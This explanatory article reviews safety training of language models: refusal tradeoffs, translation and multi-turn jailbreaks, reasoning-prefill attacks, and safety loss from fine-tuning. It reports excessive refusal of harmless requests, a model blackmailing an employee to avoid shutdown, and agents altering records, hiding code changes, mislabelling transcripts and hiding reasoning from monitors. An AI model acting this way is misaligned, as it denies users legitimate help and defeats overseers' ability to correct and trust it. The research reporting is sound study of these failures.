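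The flat refusal now earns hardly more than the dangerous answer. But multiplying the scores doesn't enforce a strict limit, which the constrained methods try to do. A borderline answer with a safety score of 0.7 and a helpfulness score of 1 would earn 0.7 and score higher than the checklist.

OpenAI also changed its rules on crime. The old policy required the model to refuse any prompt that seemed to seek advice on wrongdoing. The new policy bases the decision on whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier, so the model may describe in general terms how car thieves work. Some excessive refusals come from rules like the old one, and better training would only make a model follow such rules more faithfully.

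In the controlled comparison, external reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged responses to prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. GPT-5's unsafe responses were also milder than o3's. On prompts related to biological weapons, an automated grader rated the harm as moderate or high in 15% of GPT-5's unsafe responses, compared with 43% of o3's.

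In these results, the evidence that the model refuses more helpfully is stronger than the evidence that it refuses less often. In the automated grading of the controlled comparison, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, but only slightly for harmless ones. The scale gives a flat refusal one point and a refusal with concrete alternatives up to three, so scores on malicious prompts had much more room to improve. The safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about crime, though the researchers think the additional failures were probably less severe.

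Three 2026 papers take up different parts of this approach. *ALTSTEER* keeps the decision to refuse but steers the refusal towards explanations and constructive alternatives. *SAVeR$^2$* rewards a reasoning model for checking whether a suspicious-looking prompt is actually harmful, concluding that it isn't, and answering it. *Self-ReSET* uses a simpler reward of 1 or 0. Any safe response to a harmful prompt earns 1, while a response to a harmless prompt earns 1 only if it is safe and not a refusal. This directly penalises excessive refusal, but a bare apology in response to a harmful prompt earns as much as a useful alternative.

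### Counting the useful answers lost

A falling harmful-response rate can hide a loss of useful answers. In this invented example, a policy receives 10,000 requests before and after another round of safety training:

| Requests | Number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly safe | 9,500 | 19 refused | 95 refused |
| Safe but dangerous-sounding | 400 | 40 refused | 160 refused |
| Harmful | 100 | 20 answered harmfully | 2 answered harmfully |
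| Useful answers to safe requests | | 9,841 | 9,645 |

Harmful responses fall by 90%, but the policy also gives 196 fewer useful answers, or about 11 for each harmful response prevented. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests were harmful, more than 100 useful answers would be lost for each harmful response prevented. A red-team test contains mostly harmful requests, so it would show the drop in harmful responses but almost none of the loss in useful answers.

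Developers therefore need to report both harmful responses and refusals of harmless requests, and *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audits the two together across many models. Anthropic reports both for Claude Opus 5 (2026), which has high rates of harmless responses and some of the lowest rates of excessive refusal among recent models. OpenAI's main content-safety metric for GPT-5.6 measures only whether the output breaks OpenAI's rules, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

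Whether losing 11 useful answers is acceptable depends on the harm prevented. Few people would accept that loss to prevent a mild insult, but it is small compared with the harm a working recipe for a biological weapon could do. Yuan and colleagues note that most high-risk biology questions could serve either research or an attack, and that even a question that seems harmless can draw out dangerous details. A student who gets no answer can usually consult a textbook or a teacher, but nobody can take back a dangerous protocol once the model has provided it.

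The case against extra refusals is that they mainly affect honest users, because attackers can reword a request until it works, as o3's two answers about the firing circuit show. Refusing can also cause harm. In one of Meta's test prompts, a user on a demolition job asks how to use dynamite because a structure may soon fall and hurt people. An attacker could tell the same story, but a flat refusal would leave a real worker without even the advice to clear the area and call a licensed specialist.

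Safe completions weaken the case for blanket refusal. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, including some harmless ones, OpenAI's two controlled models were about equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness. But even if none of 620 independent prompts had drawn a dangerous answer, the true rate could still be almost 0.5%, which may be too high when one answer could contribute to mass casualties. There is still a good argument for extra refusals in a few narrowly defined areas, provided developers measure how many legitimate requests they block. OpenAI's policy is also stricter when users state a harmful intent. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information it would give to someone else.

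## When training does not carry over to new situations

Each round of RLHF trains the policy only on the prompts that developers sampled for it. In projects from 2022 and 2023, these were mostly English messages to a chat assistant, in conversations of a few turns. People now use language models in many languages, let them reason at length before answering, and give them access to email and code. When no round covers such a use, the policy is safe there only if the training generalizes from the sampled prompts.

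Training examples don't settle how a model should behave in new situations. Refusing to explain bomb-making, for example, fits both a rule against helping people cause harm and a rule against discussing explosives. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which written statement of values their earlier training documents described.

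### Other languages

Anthropic recruited its 2022 red-teamers in the United States, and Safe RLHF selected annotators partly for their English, so the reward models in both projects had little chance to learn to recognize harmful answers in a language such as Zulu. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach showed that translating harmful requests into languages with little available training text could get past GPT-4's safety training. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) still cites this as evidence that training on specific harmful requests fails against new kinds of attack. But GPT-4 is an old model, so the result doesn't show how large the gap is today.

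An average over languages can hide the problem. Suppose a policy gives harmful answers to 1% of attacks in English and 20% in a language that makes up 5% of the test. The overall rate is 1.95%, which looks like a small deterioration. By the earlier arithmetic, ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 independent prompts without a failure, so testing 20 languages separately takes about 6,000.

Another round can close this gap if speakers of the language write the prompts and judge the answers, as Korea Telecom's crowdworkers did for SURE. Translating English data is cheaper, but it would copy answers that are wrong in other countries, such as those giving the US suicide hotline number, which some of OpenAI's annotators preferred.

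### Long conversations

An attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent. Training on single messages gives limited protection against this. Self-RedTeam's training, for example, only slightly reduced the success of attacks planned over long conversations.

*MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains on whole conversations instead. Like MART, it trains an attacker alongside the target model, but its attacker plans before each message and has up to five turns. Each of the three rounds used 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts.

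The difficulty is that a reply in the second turn may be harmless in itself and still lead to a harmful one in the fifth. The researchers therefore take two possible replies, $y$ and $y'$, to the same conversation $s$, continue the conversation from each, and score how it ends. Training minimises

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\right]-\big[R_{\text{end}}-R'_{\text{end}}\big]\right)^2$$

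where $R_{\text{end}}$ and $R'_{\text{end}}$ are the final scores, which combine safety and helpfulness, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. If the two conversations end with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 and $\eta$ is 1, the loss is zero once training has raised the first reply's log-probability by 0.6 more than the second's. Two replies that were equally likely would then differ by a factor of 1.8.

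The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Zephyr-7B, a small open model. The last row shows the harmful-response rate on single messages.

| Test | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project's final attacker | 74.5% | 42.5% | 30.5% | 23.5% |
| ActorAttack, multi-turn | 43.5% | 24.5% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| RedQueen, multi-turn | 57.5% | 31.0% | 24.5% | 19.5% |
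| BeaverTails, single messages | 24.5% | 16.5% | 14.0% | 11.5% |

The improvement carried over to single messages and to two attack methods that the training did not use, ActorAttack and RedQueen. However, both methods have some connection to the training. Guo and colleagues designed their attacker's strategies by sorting existing multi-turn methods into categories, and they cite ActorAttack and RedQueen among the existing sources of such attacks.

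Against a model trained with three rounds of MART, which uses single messages, the final attacker succeeded 48.5% of the time, about twice its rate against the MTSA model. That test favours the MTSA model, which had trained against earlier versions of the same attacker. On CoSafe, a separate test that uses conversations, the harmful-response rates were closer, at 26.8% for MART and 18.8% for MTSA.

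The evidence on excessive refusal is contradictory. The paper's main results show Zephyr-7B's wrongful refusals falling from 28.3% to 23.1% on one benchmark, but its text gives a 5.62% increase in the refusal rate. Five turns is also a short conversation, and the attacker became less effective beyond that, so the experiment can't show how the trained model would behave after fifty turns with a patient human.

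### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, and developers often reward only the answer. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) tested whether safe answers come with safe reasoning. They gave five open models 313 harmful prompts, first normally and then with an attack that supplies the start of the model's reasoning.

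The researchers counted reasoning as safe if at least one sentence recognised the harmful intent and responded by refusing or changing course, or if a safety classifier judged the whole text safe. A mismatch is a response in which only the reasoning or only the answer is safe. Each cell below gives the figure for normal prompts, then the figure under attack.

| Model | Safe answers | Reasoning that acts on the harm | Mismatches |
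|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 8B | 99.4% → 97.4% | 89.1% → 52.1% | 5.8% → 37.4% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen3 8B | 99.4% → 87.9% | 90.7% → 53.4% | 2.6% → 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-Llama3 8B | 53.0% → 50.2% | 49.8% → 39.3% | 23.6% → 28.8% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen2 14B | 61.0% → 53.7% | 65.8% → 32.9% | 26.2% → 25.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% → 98.7% | 99.0% → 97.8% | 0% → 1.6% |

Gemma's answers alone understate the effect of the attack. Only 2.6% of them were unsafe, so at least 35% of its responses must have combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer. The mismatch rate is harder to interpret for the two weakest models, because it counts both kinds of mismatch together and excludes responses in which both the reasoning and the answer are unsafe.

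Zhou and colleagues call the mismatch "deceptive", although it is not evidence that a model intends to mislead anyone. It matters because anyone who can read the reasoning can read the harmful content in it, and a test that checks only the answers would miss that content.

The researchers' remedy, SARA, also rewards the reasoning. For a harmful prompt, the reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{reasoning}}\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

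where $N$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning and $k$ is the number that come before the first one to act on the harm. Suppose the reasoning scores 0.8 for safety and the answer 0.9. If the model recognises the harm after five of 20 sentences, the reward is 0.75. If it never does, the reward is 0.45.

On DeepSeek-Qwen3 8B, RECAP, a method that rewards only safe answers, made 99.4% of answers safe under the same attack, but only 57.8% of the reasoning responded to the harm. With SARA, 75.1% of the reasoning did, and 97.4% of answers were safe. Neither method transferred well to a different attack on the reasoning that was absent from training. The share of safe answers under that attack rose from 16% to 50% with RECAP and 52% with SARA, so about half of the attacks still worked.

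Rewarding the reasoning also risks teaching a model to write the sentence that the judge looks for, and developers would then lose a useful warning sign. Zhou and colleagues cite work in which reasoning became obfuscated under optimisation pressure.

### Agents that use tools

An agent can cause harm without writing anything that looks harmful, for instance by deleting a file or forwarding an email. In Anthropic's 2025 *agentic misalignment* study, researchers gave models goals in invented workplace scenarios that left no ethical way to achieve them. The models consistently took harmful actions rather than fail. In one scenario, a model facing shutdown could blackmail an employee over an affair it had discovered in his email.

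In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated whether Claude 4 behaved this way because flawed rewards had taught it to or because its safety training had not covered such situations. They concluded that the second explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of chat without tools, and further reinforcement learning on harmlessness made the behaviour less common in their experiments, which would be surprising if that training were the cause.

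In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI was not called Claude. The researchers suggest that the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. Its safety training seems to have applied partly to a character called Claude, and less to other roles.

The researchers closed part of the gap with little effort. They added tool descriptions to existing harmful chat requests and made the accompanying instructions more varied. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present. Even so, mixing these versions into reinforcement learning made behaviour in the workplace dilemmas improve slightly faster.

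Progress on one kind of agent failure doesn't rule out others. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original misalignment tests, but when Anthropic explored other simulated deployments in a 2026 follow-up, it found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) also reports incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems.

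### How later fine-tuning weakens safety

Safety can also fail to carry over to the next version of the same model. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model made it more willing to answer harmful requests, even when the new training data were harmless. This matters to companies that adapt a model to their own work and developers who add new skills between safety rounds.

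Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, tested which harmless data do the damage. They fine-tuned three open models on four datasets and then asked 5,000 harmful questions directly and 5,000 in versions strengthened by known attacks. These are some of the results for Llama 3:

| Fine-tuning data | Unsafe answers, direct questions | Unsafe answers, under attack |
|---|---|---|
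| None | 4.4% | 36.7% |
| Singapore culture | 4.1% | 29.0% |
| Python programming | 4.3% | 73.4% |
| Medical advice | 15.3% | 95.8% |
| Medical advice, reformatted | 4.5% | 70.3% |

The programming data doubled the success rate of attacks, but a test with only direct questions would not have shown this damage. The Singapore data did not damage Llama 3. Li and colleagues noticed that the answers in the Singapore data used tidy headings and lists, so they had another model rewrite the medical answers in that style without changing the meaning. This prevented nearly all of the damage on direct questions and some of the damage under attack.

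Format was only part of the explanation. Thousands of the Singapore answers contained phrases such as "as an AI". When the researchers put these answers into the medical format, Llama 3 gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of direct questions with the phrases left in and 39.3% with them removed. Asking the model to play a role often made its answers less safe. Like Claude's behaviour under other names, this suggests that safety training is tied to the model's identity as an AI assistant, and that new data can weaken this link without mentioning anything harmful.

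Qi and colleagues offered another explanation in 2024. They proposed that safety training is shallow, meaning that it mainly changes the first few words of a response. A response that opens with "I can't help with that" naturally continues as a refusal, but one that opens with "Sure" may continue much as it would have before safety training.

Fine-tuning on harmless data could then make harmful responses more common. Suppose safety training cuts the chance of a compliant opening to a dangerous request from 90% to 1%, but such an opening still has an 80% chance of leading to harmful content. The harmful-response rate falls from 72% to 0.8%. Fine-tuning on thousands of medical answers that start straight away might raise the chance of a compliant opening to 30%, which would raise the harmful-response rate to 24%.

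The 2026 results on reasoning models fit this account fairly well. When an attack supplied the opening of the reasoning, the reasoning often turned unsafe, but most models gave about as many safe answers as before. The final answer has its own opening, where the model can still refuse. Zhou and colleagues also found that internal activity in the models they examined separated harmful from harmless prompts more clearly at the start of the answer than at the start of the reasoning. But a theory about opening words doesn't easily explain why phrases such as "as an AI" matter so much, so it is probably incomplete.

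### Teaching reasons and character

If the effects of safety training depend on familiar prompts and opening words, adding more examples of the same kind may only make more cases familiar. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented dilemmas, similar to the workplace tests, in which the assistant always behaved well. The rate of misaligned actions in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

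They then generated new responses under temporary instructions to be open, honest and respectful of human decisions, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant again behaved well in every example, but it more often explained its behaviour in terms of ethics and values. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with three times as much data. The actions in the two datasets were equally good, so the difference must come from the rest of the responses, most plausibly the reasons given.

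Another dataset did as well with one twenty-eighth of that larger amount. In its conversations, the user faces the dilemma, and the assistant gives advice that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The assistant never uses a tool or faces a dilemma itself. But the advice had to be good. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

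The two approaches differed more on tests that resembled neither dataset. According to Kutasov and colleagues, training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Training on dilemmas like those in a test can therefore do more harm than good, because the test stops detecting misalignment that mostly remains.

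Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working autonomously, found training methods that improved benchmark scores for ten kinds of alignment failure. Better scores on the targeted benchmarks do not by themselves show that the fixes work in other situations, which is a reason for caution about automated fixes.

A second way to teach the principles is to train the model on documents. Anthropic's researchers trained a model on synthetic texts about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well, none of which targeted the blackmail scenario. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs with a smaller model, the benefits of such documents persisted after later reinforcement learning.

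Le and colleagues went further and used no examples of harm. They trained Llama 3 8B to agree with 45 statements of good character, such as choosing one's words with care, and to disagree with 21 statements of traits such as malice. During training, an algorithm searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the wrong reply, and the model learned to give the right one despite them. Across several sets of harmful prompts, the average failure rate fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. Training on the reversed statements made the model easier to attack by most methods, so the content of the statements mattered.

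But the trained model also refused 97.3% of the safe prompts in a benchmark of requests that sound dangerous. Le and colleagues give no figure for the starting model, so it is unclear how much of this the training caused. The model had not stopped responding altogether, since it still answered ordinary prompts and did nearly as well at maths. But its safer behaviour on new harms may have come from a habit of refusing anything that looks risky rather than from good character. The method also helped Llama 2 much less, reducing the success rate of one strong attack only from 40% to 34%.

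Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey, from the same company, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His view is less hopeful than that of *Teaching Claude Why*, but compatible with it. In that paper, Kutasov and colleagues show that some training transfers much further than other training on the tests they chose. They do not claim that it transfers everywhere, and they say their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards.

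### Which gaps another round can close

Another round of data is a good remedy when developers can produce the new situation and someone can judge the responses. That covers most languages, planned attacks over several turns, and many tasks with tools. But twenty languages, three conversation lengths, and versions with and without tools make 120 combinations, and testing each with 300 prompts would require 36,000 prompts. Developers will have to rely on transfer for most combinations. They can measure transfer by leaving some combinations out of training, such as those involving one language or one family of tools, and testing on those.

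More rounds of training against the same reward model will not help if that model doesn't score the better response higher. When Kutasov's team used Anthropic's reward model to select training examples for the workplace dilemmas, the result was even worse than the fall from 22% to 15%. Li and colleagues found that five open reward models often gave lower scores to the reformatted answers that kept models safer. In such cases, developers first need better judgements, either from people who understand the new setting or from written principles that explain what a good response is. To address unsafe reasoning behind safe answers, developers also need to change what the reward measures, because comparing more final answers would not change the reasoning.

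No round of training can protect a model from later fine-tuning. A company that hosts fine-tuning for its customers can repeat the safety tests on each new version, including adversarial tests, and can screen requests and answers with a separate classifier. If the company has published the weights, it can't require others to take either of these steps.

Agents also need limits outside the model, because a single bad action may be irreversible. An agent without permission to send email cannot blackmail anyone by email, no matter how poorly its training carries over. A rule that a person must approve every deletion works the same way in any language. Monitoring can catch some of the harmful actions these limits allow, but developers can't rely on an agent's written reasoning to reveal its intentions. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving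 problems without writing its reasoning down. This is one reason his team is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.
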